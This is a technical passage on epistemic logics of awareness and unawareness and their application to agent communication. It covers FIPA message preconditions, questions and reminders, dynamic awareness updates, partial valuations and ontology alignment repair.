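| Situation | With quantifiers | Ågotnes and Alechina |
|---|---|---|
| i knows that she is missing something | E_i ∃x ¬A_i x | E_i ¬C_i |
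| i knows that j is aware of something she isn't | E_i ∃x(A_j x ∧ ¬A_i x) | E_i ¬R_ji |
| i is unsure whether she is aware of everything | ¬E_i ∀x A_i x ∧ ¬E_i ¬∀x A_i x | ¬E_i C_i ∧ ¬E_i ¬C_i |

Satisfiability in this logic is PSPACE-complete, as it is for Lorini and Song's belief bases. Ågotnes and Alechina also separate what is true in a world from that world's language, which covers only what agents there could be aware of. In their example, nobody in the Middle Ages could be aware that a hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron, though this was arguably true even then.

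This logic cannot express "there is something that both Bob and Carol are aware of and Alice isn't", because C and R only compare whole awareness sets. With quantifiers, this can be written as ∃x(A_b x ∧ A_c x ∧ ¬A_a x).

For most purposes in communication, E_i ¬R_ji is more useful than E_i ¬C_i. E_i ¬C_i is true of nearly any sensible person and gives her no reason to ask one colleague rather than another, whereas E_i ¬R_ji gives her a reason to ask j. But neither formula requires the missing items to be relevant. The oncologist may be aware of many operas that the doctor has never heard of, which is no reason to refer a patient to her.

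### A separate state space for each vocabulary

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the impossibility result without using formulas. Modica and Rustichini had already distinguished objective states from the subjective states that a single agent can conceive of, and the paper extends this distinction to several agents.

Schipper illustrates their structures with the owner of a firm and a potential buyer. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit, ℓ, and the buyer of a possible innovation, n. Neither is aware of the other's atom, and neither knows whether his or her own is true. The model has four spaces:

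| Vocabulary | States | Role |
|---|---|---|
| {n, ℓ} | four, one for each combination | the modeller's full description |
| {ℓ} | lawsuit, no lawsuit | what the owner can conceive of |
| {n} | innovation, no innovation | what the buyer can conceive of |
| none | one | how each pictures the other's view |

Projections connect the spaces by dropping atoms. At any state of the full space, the owner considers both states of the {ℓ} space possible. At each of those, the buyer considers possible only the single state of the empty space, which has no vocabulary. So the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. The owner's model is the part of the structure made up of the {ℓ} space and the empty space.

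An event consists of a set of states in one space, its base space, and every state in richer spaces that projects into that set. Its negation has the same base space. States that lack the vocabulary for an event therefore belong neither to the event nor to its negation, so Heifetz and colleagues give up the assumption that all states are real possibilities. An agent knows an event if every state she considers possible belongs to it. She is aware of the event if those states have the vocabulary for it.

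Their structures satisfy necessitation and all three axioms of Dekel and colleagues, so the impossibility proof fails for them, at line 3. The agent still never knows U(E), but the event "she doesn't know U(E)" now consists of just the states that have the vocabulary for E. An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know that event, since all the states she considers possible lie outside it. Her not knowing it no longer contradicts necessitation, which only requires her to know the set of all states across all the spaces.

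### How far the two approaches agree

In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo translate between these structures and awareness structures. They turn an awareness structure into one with separate spaces by copying every world once for each set of atoms. The reverse translation leaves the states unchanged. A formula about explicit knowledge keeps its truth value under translation wherever its vocabulary is available.

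With S5 accessibility, the equivalence holds when atoms generate awareness and agents know what they are aware of, so it doesn't cover the computing reading. It also requires a weak notion of validity, where a formula is valid if it is never false. If validity meant truth at every state, even p ∨ ¬p would not be valid, because it has no truth value at states that lack p.

The translation also left out implicit knowledge, which Belardinelli and Schipper later added to the structures of Heifetz and colleagues. Gaia Belardinelli and Rasmus Rendsvig's Kripke lattices start from an ordinary Kripke model and copy it for every set of atoms, keeping only those atoms in the copy. Accessibility still represents information, while a separate map sends each world to its counterpart in the copy with just the atoms the agent is aware of. These lattices match the structures of Heifetz and colleagues for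 explicit knowledge. They also match awareness structures with atom-generated awareness when the language includes implicit knowledge. Without quantifiers, the choice between these models is therefore mostly a matter of convenience.

Knowledge of one's own unawareness is harder to add. Halpern and Rêgo wrote in 2009 that it was not clear how to capture it directly in the approach of Heifetz and colleagues. The example of the firm's owner shows the difficulty. He considers only states whose vocabulary is {ℓ}, and he is aware of everything in that vocabulary. If "everything" meant everything in the vocabulary of the state, he would know that he is aware of everything, although at the actual state he is not.

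The 2009 logic avoids this because an agent can consider a world possible even if it has atoms she is unaware of. Without quantifiers, its implicit knowledge operator obeys the same axioms as knowledge in the structures of Heifetz and colleagues. Awareness of φ can then be defined as I_i(φ ∨ ¬φ), which is true when φ has a truth value at every world she considers possible. This definition agrees with her awareness set as long as every atom she is unaware of is missing from at least one of those worlds.

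## What an agent can assert, ask and answer

The logics described so far cover what agents know and can think about, but they have no rules for when one agent may tell another something. Designers of software agents have written such rules in agent communication languages, which define each type of message by what its sender believes and intends. One such language comes from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body of companies and universities. Its message library, FIPA (2002), covers 22 types, including "inform", "refuse" and "not-understood".

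### The conditions on an "inform" message

FIPA gives each message a feasibility precondition, which must hold before an agent can send it, and a rational effect, which is the reason for sending it. Write B_i φ for "agent i believes φ" and U_i φ for "i is unsure about φ but thinks it more likely than not". For i to inform j that φ:

- the precondition is B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ ∨ U_j φ ∨ U_j ¬φ);
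- the rational effect is B_j φ.

So the sender must believe φ and must not already believe that the receiver has a view on it. The sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver thinks. It can't count on the receiver coming to believe φ, since the receiver may not trust it. But the receiver is entitled to conclude that the sender believes φ.

B stands for implicit belief and obeys the logic KD45, which replaces principle T of S5 with the weaker requirement that beliefs be consistent. FIPA's agents are therefore logically omniscient. This has an odd consequence that FIPA doesn't mention. Suppose φ is a logical truth:

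1. By necessitation, j believes φ.
2. By necessitation again, i believes that j believes φ.
3. So the second half of the precondition fails, and i may not inform j that φ.

An agent that follows the standard cannot tell another agent a theorem, or a consequence of something it believes the other agent believes. For example, if it believes that the other agent has the facts that determine the weekday of July 26, 5018, it may not tell that agent what the weekday is.

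### Explicit knowledge in place of belief

We can adapt these conditions to explicit knowledge by replacing each B with E and dropping the U terms, which have no counterpart in the awareness logics above. To inform j that φ, the sender i then needs E_i φ ∧ ¬E_i(E_j φ ∨ E_j ¬φ), and the intended effect is E_j φ. FIPA doesn't cover this version, so the results below are derived here. They use Fagin and Halpern's definition with S5 accessibility, and assume that atoms generate awareness and that agents know what they are aware of.

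A speaker can assert φ only if At(φ) lies in her awareness set, because E_i φ implies A_i φ. The cook who isn't thinking about her phone can't assert that it is black, or even that it is either black or not black.

The same limit applies to admitting ignorance. To say "I don't know whether φ", a speaker must explicitly know ¬E_i φ ∧ ¬E_i ¬φ. This formula has the same atoms as φ, so she must be aware of φ. FIPA's original agents have no such limit. By principle 5, an agent with no belief about neutrinos believes that it has none, and could say so without ever having heard of them.

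Limited awareness also makes a speaker's descriptions coarser. If the modeller uses n atoms, there are up to 2ⁿ states. A speaker who is aware of k of these atoms can settle only those k, so she has at most 2ᵏ complete descriptions, each of which fits up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states. Suppose the cook is aware of p, "the oven should be at 180 degrees", and r, "the oven is on", but not of q, "my phone is black":

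| Her fullest description | States it fits, as values of p, r and q |
|---|---|
| p ∧ r | true, true, true; true, true, false |
| p ∧ ¬r | true, false, true; true, false, false |
| ¬p ∧ r | false, true, true; false, true, false |
| ¬p ∧ ¬r | false, false, true; false, false, false |

An agent who is aware of only two of the modeller's three atoms can describe four situations where the modeller can describe eight, and she can't single out any one of the eight. If equivalent statements count as one, the modeller can make 2⁸ = 256 different statements about the world and she can make 2⁴ = 16.

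In other ways the new version is more permissive than FIPA's. Suppose a friend explicitly knows that the cook's information determines the colour of her phone and that she isn't thinking about it. FIPA's precondition forbids him to remind her that it is black, because he believes that she already believes it. The new precondition allows the reminder, because she doesn't explicitly know the colour.

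Even a logical truth can now be worth saying. Agent i may tell j "q or not q" exactly when i is aware of q and doesn't explicitly know that j is aware of it too. This seems right, since "Either your keys are in the car or they aren't" is a reasonable remark to someone who may not have thought of the car.

Linguists have a similar rule for ordinary conversation. In *Redundant Utterances & Awareness Dynamics*, Crone (2017) quotes Büring's version, "Don't say known things, don't ask for known things!", and studies speakers who break it. Reminders break the rule if "known" means implicitly known, but not if it means explicitly known.

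The intended effect of asserting φ is harder to achieve when the hearer j is unaware of some atom in φ. Deleting the worlds where φ is false then gives j only implicit knowledge of φ. For j to know φ explicitly, the message must also enlarge j's awareness set, and dynamic awareness logics have separate operators for this.

### What a yes/no question requires and does

FIPA defines the yes/no question, "query-if", as a request that the hearer inform the asker whether φ is true. The asker must have no belief about φ, must not consider either answer more likely, and must not already believe that the hearer intends to tell it.

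These conditions are all negative, so an agent who is unaware of φ can meet them when E replaces B. She satisfies ¬E_i φ ∧ ¬E_i ¬φ and would qualify to ask a question she can't formulate. A better condition is E_i(¬E_i φ ∧ ¬E_i ¬φ), meaning that she explicitly knows that she doesn't know whether φ. This implies that she is aware of φ.

Asking an open question requires less awareness than asking a yes/no question. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo point out that "Is angle x 30 degrees?" puts a proposition to the student, while "What is the measure of angle x?" doesn't suggest any particular value. The asker of an open question therefore doesn't have to be aware of the answer. A doctor can ask an oncologist "Which drug would you use?" without having heard of the drug the oncologist names.

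FIPA's analysis of open questions doesn't account for this. It treats "What is your destination?" as short for "What is your destination: Paris, Rome, …?", where the full list of options is too long to spell out. The doctor couldn't complete such a list even with unlimited time, because the right drug isn't in his vocabulary.

The effect of a yes/no question on the hearer is easiest to see with the phone. The phone is in fact black, and a friend asks the cook whether it is:

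1. The question doesn't rule out any worlds, so I q is still true.
2. The question mentions q, so q enters her awareness set and A q becomes true.
3. Together these give E q, and she answers "yes".

If the phone weren't black, she would answer "no" to the same question. The friend has told her nothing about the phone, but she now explicitly knows something she didn't know before he asked.

Once a hearer is aware of φ, she can always reply truthfully, because exactly one of three things is true: she explicitly knows φ, she explicitly knows ¬φ, or she explicitly knows that she knows neither. None of these is true of a hearer who remains unaware of φ.

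### Four kinds of silence

An agent who says nothing about φ may be in any of these positions:

| The agent | Condition | When someone asks "φ?" |
|---|---|---|
| has the information but isn't thinking about it | I_j φ or I_j ¬φ, but ¬A_j φ | becomes aware of φ and answers |
| lacks the concept | ¬A_j φ | doesn't understand the question |
| is uncertain | A_j φ, ¬E_j φ and ¬E_j ¬φ | can say "I don't know" |
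| is unwilling to tell | E_j φ or E_j ¬φ | refuses or stays silent |

Until someone asks, an observer can't tell these cases apart. Someone who takes silence to mean a lack of information will be wrong about the first and the last. Asking helps, but it also changes the first agent, who stops being unaware. (An agent may also keep quiet strategically, so that a listener stays unaware.)

FIPA's separate protocol for questions (FIPA 2000) lists four replies: "inform", "refuse", "not-understood" and "failure". An agent sends "refuse" if it has no knowledge of φ or if it doesn't want the asker to know. A refusal includes a reason, but the reason may be the constant "true", which explains nothing, so the asker can't always tell whether the agent doesn't know or doesn't want to tell.

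An agent that lacks a concept used in a message can reply with "not-understood". In FIPA's example, an agent sends this reply to a query because it doesn't recognise the ontology, the vocabulary in which the sender wrote the query. "Not-understood" is the only message in FIPA's library that every compliant agent must support. FIPA concedes that no formula can fully capture its meaning.

Awareness logic also has difficulty with this reply. To say which message it didn't understand, the agent has to repeat the message, including the unfamiliar term. An agent can repeat a word without being able to think about what it stands for, but atom-generated awareness doesn't distinguish the two abilities. A rule that messages may contain only atoms their sender is aware of would therefore need an exception for quotations.

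### Assumptions that last until someone names them

The cook's information about her phone was correct. People also overlook possibilities that their information leaves open, and then act as if those possibilities were false. *Now that you mention it* (Franke and de Jager, 2008) models this behaviour and how conversation changes it.

In one example, Little Bo Peep has lost her keys. She checks her pockets and a couple of other places, then gives up. Little Jack Horner asks whether she left them in the car, and she slaps her forehead and goes to look. On standard theories of meaning, a question conveys no information, so its effect on her needs explaining.

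Franke and de Jager represent Bo by two components. One is the set of worlds that her information leaves open. The other is an awareness state, which lists the atoms she is unaware of and the truth value she tacitly assumes for each. She entertains only the worlds that fit both components. At first she assumes that the keys are neither in the car nor in the sugar jar:

| Stage | Her information leaves open | She entertains |
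|---|---|---|
| Before the search | pocket, nail, phone, car, sugar jar | pocket, nail, phone |
| After checking three places | car, sugar jar | nothing |
| After Jack's question | car, sugar jar | car |

After the search she has run out of possibilities, so she gives up. Jack's question removes the car from her list of unmentioned atoms, which also removes her assumption that the keys aren't there. The sugar jar is still on that list, so in the model she becomes certain that the keys are in the car. Jack never said so, and it may not be true. In one ending of the story she finds the keys days later in the sugar jar.

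Franke and de Jager call these assumptions "implicit beliefs", but they differ from implicit knowledge. The cook implicitly knows the colour of her phone because it follows from her information, and her knowledge becomes explicit when someone mentions the colour. Bo has no evidence about the car, and her assumption disappears when someone mentions it.

Nobody has to intend this effect. In their variations on the story, a television show about a man who left his keys in his car has the same effect on Bo, and so does a passing motorist's horn.

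Franke and de Jager limit this account to inattention, as when a teenager who argues for unprotected sex sees the problem as soon as someone mentions AIDS. In the 1970s, before anyone had identified the disease, mentioning it could not have had this effect. The economists' models of unawareness usually also cover cases like the second, where hearing a word may not be enough.

The account also covers probabilities. Suppose that if Bo were aware of every hiding place, she would give 0.24 to each of pocket, nail, phone and car, and 0.04 to the sugar jar. Before the search, she is thinking about only three of these places and gives each a third. If Jack then mentions the car, she gives each of the four a quarter. The new figures come from the background probabilities she would have with full awareness, which the modeller has to stipulate, just as Fagin and Halpern's modeller has to stipulate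 awareness sets.

### Why the speaker mentioned it

A hearer can learn more from a suggestion than its literal content. In another of Franke and de Jager's examples, Farmer Pickles wants to bake a cake but has no eggs. Bob, an expert baker, asks whether Pickles has thought of making shortbread. He hasn't, and he doesn't know whether shortbread needs eggs.

Let p be the probability Pickles gives to shortbread needing them. Successful shortbread is worth 1, a failed bake −1 and not baking 0. The expected value of trying is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so on his own judgement he should try only if p is below one half.

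Suppose p is higher. If shortbread needed eggs, Bob's suggestion would gain Pickles nothing, since his best choice would still be not to bake. If it doesn't need eggs, the suggestion gains him 1. Bob knows the recipe and is trying to help, so Pickles can infer that shortbread doesn't need eggs. Franke and de Jager write that an utterance can be relevant "even if semantically uninformative".

The inference depends on Bob being expert, helpful and aware that Pickles has overlooked shortbread. *The Relevance of Awareness* (Franke and de Jager, 2007) gives a case where the speaker isn't an expert. Alice asks Bob whether shortbread will trigger his allergies. He is allergic only to nuts, so the question doesn't change what he should do. Asking is still sensible, because she doesn't know whether he has thought of it.

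The same paper has an example with "might". Bob is about to bake a cake for Alice. Baking is worth 1 if she likes cake and 0.5 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Alice then remarks that the eggs might be off, in which case baking is worth −5. Bob should still bake if he puts the risk below 1 in 11, and shouldn't if he puts it above 1 in 6. In between, it depends on how likely Alice is to enjoy the cake. Bob has to supply the probability that the eggs are off himself, unless he reasons that she wouldn't have mentioned them without good cause.

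### Taking back an assertion

Tacit assumptions also make assertions less stable. Suppose a hearer is unaware of p, "the library is open", and assumes it is true. Someone tells her q, "Mary will study there tonight". In Franke and de Jager's model, the hearer discards only worlds that she entertains, so she discards the world where p is true and q is false. She keeps the world where both are false because she doesn't entertain it. If someone then asks whether the library is open, she starts to entertain that world too and no longer believes q.

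This can't happen to explicit knowledge of facts in Fagin and Halpern's logic. If an agent becomes aware of more atoms while her information stays the same, I_i q remains true and her awareness set only grows, so E_i q remains true as well. Franke and de Jager get a different result because their agents' beliefs rest on assumptions as well as information. Their result is more realistic for ordinary conversation.

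They also defend it against the alternative, in which q rules out every world where q is false, including those the hearer isn't considering. But the speaker may have been making the same assumption as the hearer, and may not stand by q without it. The hearer can't ask about this at the time, because she hasn't noticed the assumption either. She has to remember what people told her and reconsider it later, which is difficult both to do and to model.

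A listener can use the effect deliberately. Suppose A announces that she plans to go to a party. If B answers that Diana could turn up, A may change her mind. Bledin and Rawlins, in *Epistemic resistance moves*, call this a resistance move, since B neither agrees nor disagrees. On their account, B draws A's attention to a question she had not been considering. *Resistance and Resolution* (Bledin and Rawlins 2020) develops this into a theory of how a shift in attention changes beliefs, in which attention determines how fine-grained a speaker's picture of the situation is. The FIPA library has no message for this purpose. "Disconfirm" requires the sender to believe that the proposition is false, but B may have no idea whether Diana is coming.

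### Can anyone check these conditions?

All of these conditions concern the sender's state of mind. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asks whether an independent observer could determine that an agent conforms to them. Checking conformance is a serious problem for conditions like FIPA's, because there is no general method for working out what an arbitrary program believes. FIPA lets a simple program's goals and intentions be only implicit in its "call stack and programming assumptions", and says it has not solved conformance testing.

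Replacing belief with explicit knowledge doesn't help, since the observer must also establish what the agent is aware of. If an agent sincerely asserts something about q, it is aware of q, but silence about q, however long, doesn't prove that it is unaware of q, as the four cases above show. With Lorini and Song's belief bases, a designer could read the agent's awareness set from its stored formulas. In an open system, though, the other agents belong to other people, who may not want to share their databases.

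Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, rejects conditions on mental states because many applications bring together independent agents of different designs, "whose beliefs and intentions cannot be uniformly determined". Singh instead defines messages by the public commitments they create, so an agent that informs another that φ becomes answerable for φ, whatever it privately believes. An observer who has a record of the messages and can find out whether φ is true can then tell whether the agent has broken its commitment.

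Logical omniscience is less of a problem for commitments than for beliefs. It is absurd to say that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, but it is normal to hold someone to the consequences of what they said, including those they never thought of. Commitments are therefore the better basis for judging whether an agent has kept to the rules. They are much less useful to an agent deciding what to say, because it still has to estimate what its listener knows and has thought of.

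Unawareness also complicates commitments. FIPA's "agree" message lets an agent attach a condition to a promise, but the agent can only write conditions it is aware of. If A wasn't thinking about Diana, she couldn't have promised to come to the party "unless Diana is there". A commitment-based language needs a rule for whether A's promise still binds her after B mentions Diana.

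## Making another agent aware of a proposition

A speaker who asserts φ to someone who has never thought of one of its atoms has to tell her that φ is true and also make her aware of that atom. Dynamic awareness logics model the second step with operations that change her awareness set. The simplest of these operations often has the unwanted effect that the hearer learns whether an atom is true when the speaker has only mentioned it.

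### Considering and neglecting

The basic operations come from van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*. They start from general awareness, where an awareness set may contain any formulas, and define three changes to a model:

- considering χ, written [+χ], adds χ to the agent's awareness set at every world;
- neglecting χ, written [−χ], removes χ from the set at every world;
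- implicitly observing χ, written [!χ], deletes the worlds where χ is false and leaves the awareness sets alone.

The formula [+χ]φ means that φ is true after the agent considers χ. An announcement that the hearer consciously takes in is an implicit observation followed by the act of considering what was announced.

The logic is complete, and the proof works by rewriting. Each operation has equivalences that push it inwards until it disappears. For considering, they include:

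- [+χ]A χ ↔ ⊤;
- [+χ]A φ ↔ A φ, if φ and χ are different formulas;
- [+χ]I φ ↔ I [+χ]φ.

Any question about what an agent will know after one of these operations therefore reduces to a question about what is true now.

Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada use the operations to recast logical omniscience. An agent who explicitly knows φ → ψ and φ has only implicit knowledge of ψ, and she has to do something to make it explicit. In their logic, considering ψ is enough:

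E(φ → ψ) → (E φ → [+ψ]E ψ)

This is too generous as an account of inference because it equates thinking about a conclusion with seeing that it follows. They concede that someone may be aware of the premises and think about the conclusion without seeing that it follows from them.

An agent who neglects χ loses her explicit knowledge of χ but keeps the information, since E χ → [−χ]I χ is valid. If she considers χ again, her explicit knowledge returns. For example, the cook stops thinking about the colour of her phone but remembers it when a friend asks.

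Adding atoms usually models conversation more naturally than adding single formulas, because adding the formula p to a general awareness set doesn't also add ¬p. In *Becoming Aware of Propositional Variables*, van Ditmarsch and French (2011) study the version with atoms, prove that their logic is decidable, and give a complete axiom system. Agents can also become aware of one another. *Awareness and Forgetting of Facts and Agents* (2009) models an agent who discovers or forgets that another agent exists, and *Semantics for Knowledge and Change of Awareness* (2014) includes an agent who becomes aware of herself.

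### Changes that other agents miss

These operations are public even when they represent private thinking. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada give a model with one world, where p is true and neither of two agents is aware of p. If agent 1 considers p, it is added to her awareness set at that world. Agent 2 regards only that world as possible, so he now implicitly knows that agent 1 is aware of p, although he has had no sign of it.

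Event models solve this problem, as they did for private messages. The most general version comes from van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada (2012), in *Action models for knowledge and awareness*. Besides its precondition, each event e has:

- a set A⁺_i(e) of atoms that agent i becomes aware of;
- a set A⁻_i(e) of atoms that i becomes unaware of;
- a postcondition for each atom p, which is a formula post(e, p).

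The product update builds the new worlds and arrows in the usual way. At the new world (w, e), agent i's awareness set is (𝒜_i(w) ∪ A⁺_i(e)) \ A⁻_i(e), and p is true if and only if post(e, p) was true at w. In most events post(e, p) is p, so the facts stay the same.

A private change has the same structure as Carol's private message to Alice. In event e, agent 1 becomes aware of p. In event f, nothing happens, and f is the only event agent 2 considers possible. After e, agent 1 is aware of p, but agent 2 still believes that she isn't. An agent can also be wrong about her own awareness. If e instead removes p from her awareness set and she considers only f possible, she is no longer aware of p but implicitly believes that she is. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada call this unconscious neglecting.

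Whether an agent becomes aware of a proposition can also depend on the facts. Suppose an agent becomes aware of p only at the worlds where φ is true, and cannot tell the event of becoming aware from the event of not becoming aware. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues class this as a change of awareness without a change of knowledge. That is right only if she can't inspect her own awareness. Otherwise, she would notice that she had become aware of p and infer φ.

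They also define an awareness announcement, which announces φ and then makes everyone aware of the atoms in φ. The order matters in their example, an announcement that the audience is unaware that Valencia oranges mature in November. This statement is true when the speaker begins and false once everyone has heard it. If the awareness change came first, the statement would already be false and nobody could truthfully announce it.

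Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define explicit knowledge as speculative knowledge plus awareness, but they have no complete axiom system for it. In ordinary event models, an equivalence moves the update past the knowledge operator. The corresponding equivalence fails for speculative knowledge because the agent may be aware of different atoms before and after the event.

### When mentioning an atom reveals its truth value

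When the friend asked the cook about her phone, the question alone made the cook's implicit knowledge explicit. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada state the general form, I φ → [+φ]E φ, as a valid principle of their logic. So if an agent implicitly knows p, merely mentioning p to her reveals that it is true. If she implicitly knows ¬p, and atoms generate awareness, mentioning p gives her explicit knowledge of ¬p. This is right for the cook, who needed only a reminder, but wrong for a hearer who has never come across the subject.

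Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Alfred, an English football supporter who ignores other sports. He knows England played football yesterday but not who won, and he has no idea there was also a rugby match. While looking for the football result, he sees a headline saying that the English team faced a complicated rugby match. He should now wonder who won it.

Let f be "England won the football" and r "England won the rugby". The model has two worlds, one where f is true and one where it is false. Every atom must have a truth value at every world, so the modeller has to choose a value for r, and makes it true at both. Alfred's awareness set is {f}. If reading the headline only adds r to this set, Alfred then explicitly knows that England won the rugby, which was not in the headline.

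Their remedy is an event model that also changes r. In the event that actually occurs, Alfred becomes aware of r, and r becomes false. In another event, possible only if f is true, r becomes true and Alfred's awareness stays the same. He can't tell which event has occurred, so the update gives three worlds:

| World | f | r | Alfred is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual | true | false | f and r |
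| second | false | false | f and r |
| third | true | true | f only |

Alfred is now aware of the rugby match and doesn't know who won, as intended. But the update has odd side effects. England won the rugby in the original model but lost it in the updated one. Alfred also considers it possible that he is unaware of the match he has just read about. And since r → f is true at all three worlds, he explicitly knows that if England won the rugby, it also won the football, although nothing in the headline supports this.

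Van Ditmarsch and colleagues defend changing r by arguing that an atom's truth value is a "don't care" value when nobody is aware of the atom. This is reasonable if r was only a placeholder, but not if another agent in the model watched the rugby.

A more symmetrical event model avoids all of these side effects. It has two events that can always happen and that Alfred can't tell apart, and both make him aware of r. The actual event leaves the truth value of r as it was, and the other reverses it. This produces four worlds, one for each combination of f and r, with the actual facts unchanged. A friend who watched the rugby can tell the two events apart, so she still knows who won.

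The modeller could also have started with those four worlds. Adding r to Alfred's awareness set would then have left him uncertain about r, with no need for special events. In the older logics, raising awareness of p discloses its truth value only when p has the same value at every world the agent considers possible. Van den Berg (2020) therefore overstates the point in *Forgetting Agent Awareness* by saying that raising awareness of p in these logics comes with disclosing its truth value. The drawback of starting with all the worlds is that the modeller has to foresee every atom that might come up, and each one can double the number of worlds.

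### Leaving the truth value undefined

*Unawareness in Multi-Agent Systems with Partial Valuations* (van den Berg, Atencia and Euzenat, 2020) lets an atom have no truth value at some worlds. An agent can therefore learn that a proposition exists without learning whether it is true. The model doesn't need a separate set listing the propositions each agent is aware of, because an agent is unaware of p when p is undefined at the worlds she considers possible. A formula has a truth value at a world only if all its atoms do, so an agent can know p ∨ q only if she is aware of both p and q.

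The difficult part is letting two agents in one model have different vocabularies. Suppose p is true at the actual world w, a is aware of p, and b isn't. In an ordinary S5 model, every agent considers the actual world possible. Agent b would then consider w possible, and because p has a value at w, b would count as aware of p.

Van den Berg and colleagues therefore drop full reflexivity. An agent considers v possible from w if she has an arrow from w to v and another from v to itself. Agent b has no arrow from w to w, only one from w to a world where p is undefined. Three conditions keep the arrows orderly:

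- **Weak reflexivity:** if an agent has an arrow from w to itself and one from w to v, she also has one from v to itself.
- **Specification:** if she has an arrow from w to v, every atom with a value at v also has one at w.
- **Consideration consistency:** if she has arrows from w to both v and u, the same atoms have values at v and u.

Specification lets an agent have fewer atoms than the world she is in, but not more. Under consideration consistency, she cannot be aware of p at one world she considers possible and unaware of it at another. If she is in world w and considers w possible, she therefore has the same atoms at w and at every world she can reach from it in one step.

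Instead of a single actual world, each agent can have a "reflection" of the world in its own vocabulary. In one example, agent a's reflection contains only the atom p and agent b's contains only q. The reflections have to be consistent, so two agents can't give opposite truth values to an atom they share.

The operation of raising awareness of p, written +p, duplicates each world where p is undefined. It makes p true in one copy and false in the other, and both copies keep the arrows of the original. Suppose Alfred has found the football result but hasn't yet seen the headline. One world is enough to represent him. Later someone tells him that England won the rugby:

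| Stage | Worlds Alfred considers possible | Football | Rugby |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the headline | f true, r undefined | knows England won | unaware of the match |
| after +r | f true, r true; f true, r false | knows England won | doesn't know who won |
| after !r | f true, r true | knows England won | knows England won |

Alfred still knows everything about football that he knew before the headline. More generally, an agent who knew a formula φ before the update still knows it afterward if φ doesn't contain r, however many agents φ mentions. This is because each copy agrees with its original on every atom except r, and there is an arrow between two copies exactly when there was one between their originals. An agent who considered only φ-worlds possible before the update therefore considers only φ-worlds possible after it. Induction on the structure of φ extends the argument to knowledge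 about knowledge.

Raising awareness of k new atoms turns each world into up to 2ᵏ copies. The model ends up as large as one that contained all the atoms from the start, but it grows only when somebody brings up a new atom. Duplication also makes the new atom independent of everything the agent already knows. If "Alfred's team won the cup" implies "Alfred's team won the final", someone has to tell Alfred so in another message. Duplication doesn't assign probabilities to the new possibilities either, although *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) adds probability to a logic of awareness change.

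Partial valuations can't represent the cook. If she is unaware of q, q has no value at any world she considers possible, so the model can't include what she knows about it. Asking her the colour of her phone would therefore leave her uncertain, when it should remind her that the phone is black. Partial valuations suit a hearer who lacks a concept, while the older semantics suits one who has the concept but isn't thinking about it. Event models with ordinary valuations can handle a conversation that includes both cases, because the modeller can choose for each atom whether mentioning it restores information or creates uncertainty. But the modeller must still specify all the atoms in advance.

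The duplication can also give the hearer a wrong picture of other agents. In the earlier example, a knows p and b has never heard of it. From a's reflection, b has an arrow to a world v where p is undefined, and both agents have arrows from v to itself. Raising awareness of p splits v into a p-world and a not-p-world. The copies keep all the arrows, so a can't tell them apart. Agent b therefore concludes that a doesn't know whether p is true, although a knows that it is and may even be the one who mentioned it. When b hears a new word from someone, b should at least consider it possible that the speaker knows more about it. Van den Berg and colleagues call the 2020 semantics a "first view", and this is one place where it needs refining.

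### What the second shop owner learns about the first

A similar question arises for Awareness Logic with Partition, in which one store owner, b, had never heard of the cheap supply route n. Kubono and colleagues sketch an operation [+φ]^i_j that adds the atoms of φ to 𝒜^i_j, the set of atoms j is aware of from i's viewpoint. They state that once b becomes aware of n, he explicitly knows that a knows his decision:

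[+n]^b_b E^b_b E^b_a p_b is true at w1.

Under the paper's printed definition, E^b_a p_b is still false at w1 after the update. The operation adds n to 𝒜^b_b, b's own awareness as he sees it, and leaves every other awareness set and every indistinguishability relation unchanged, so b reaches the same worlds as before.

Recalculating b's own relation from his new awareness set doesn't help. He could then tell w1 from w2 and would reach only w1, but 𝒜^b_a still lacks n. So in b's view, a can't tell w1 from w2, and her information doesn't separate w2 from w4, where b doesn't expand. He therefore still thinks she doesn't know his decision.

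The claim becomes true if we also add n to 𝒜^b_a and recalculate both relations. Then a, as b sees her, reaches only w1 from w1. The version with the corrected completeness proof still contains the original definition and claim. The change it needs is small, but it matters for communication because telling b about the route doesn't settle whether b thinks a has heard of it, and a private message to b gives him no reason to think so.

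Even the repaired claim depends on the disclosure problem. At w1, b considers only w1 possible, so he implicitly knows that the route exists, and any mention of it makes this knowledge explicit. If b instead has no information about the route, then at w1 he considers w1, w2, w5 and w6 possible, the four worlds where he expands. Once n is added to both awareness sets, a, as b sees her, knows his decision at w1 and w5, where the route exists, but not at w2 and w6, where it doesn't. So b knows that *if* there is such a route, she knows what he will do, which is about as much as he should learn from a mere mention.

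### Agents that don't share a vocabulary

Most dynamic epistemic logics assume what van den Berg and colleagues call public signature awareness, meaning that every agent is aware of the whole vocabulary of every other agent. A designer who builds all the agents can arrange this. In an open system, agents from different designers meet without having agreed on a shared vocabulary, and new agents may later bring terms that nobody foresaw.

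Such agents often organise their terms in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records, for instance, that every whale is an animal. To communicate, they use an alignment, a set of correspondences between terms in two ontologies. Van den Berg, Atencia and Euzenat, in *Agent Ontology Alignment Repair through Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, point out that agents might not be given an alignment in advance, and that it should be revisable when communication fails or new information contradicts it.

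In the Alignment Repair Game, agents use their alignment to talk about objects and repair it when communication fails. Suppose the alignment says that whatever b calls a "fish", a calls a "gill-breather". The agents come across a whale, which b's ontology counts as a fish and a's counts as a lung-breather. The correspondence leads to a contradiction, so they apply an adaptation operator, such as deleting the correspondence or replacing it with a weaker one. According to *Cultural Knowledge Evolution in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (LIG, 2021), which summarizes van den Berg's doctoral thesis at that Grenoble computing laboratory, agents in experiments with the game improve their alignments and come to communicate successfully.

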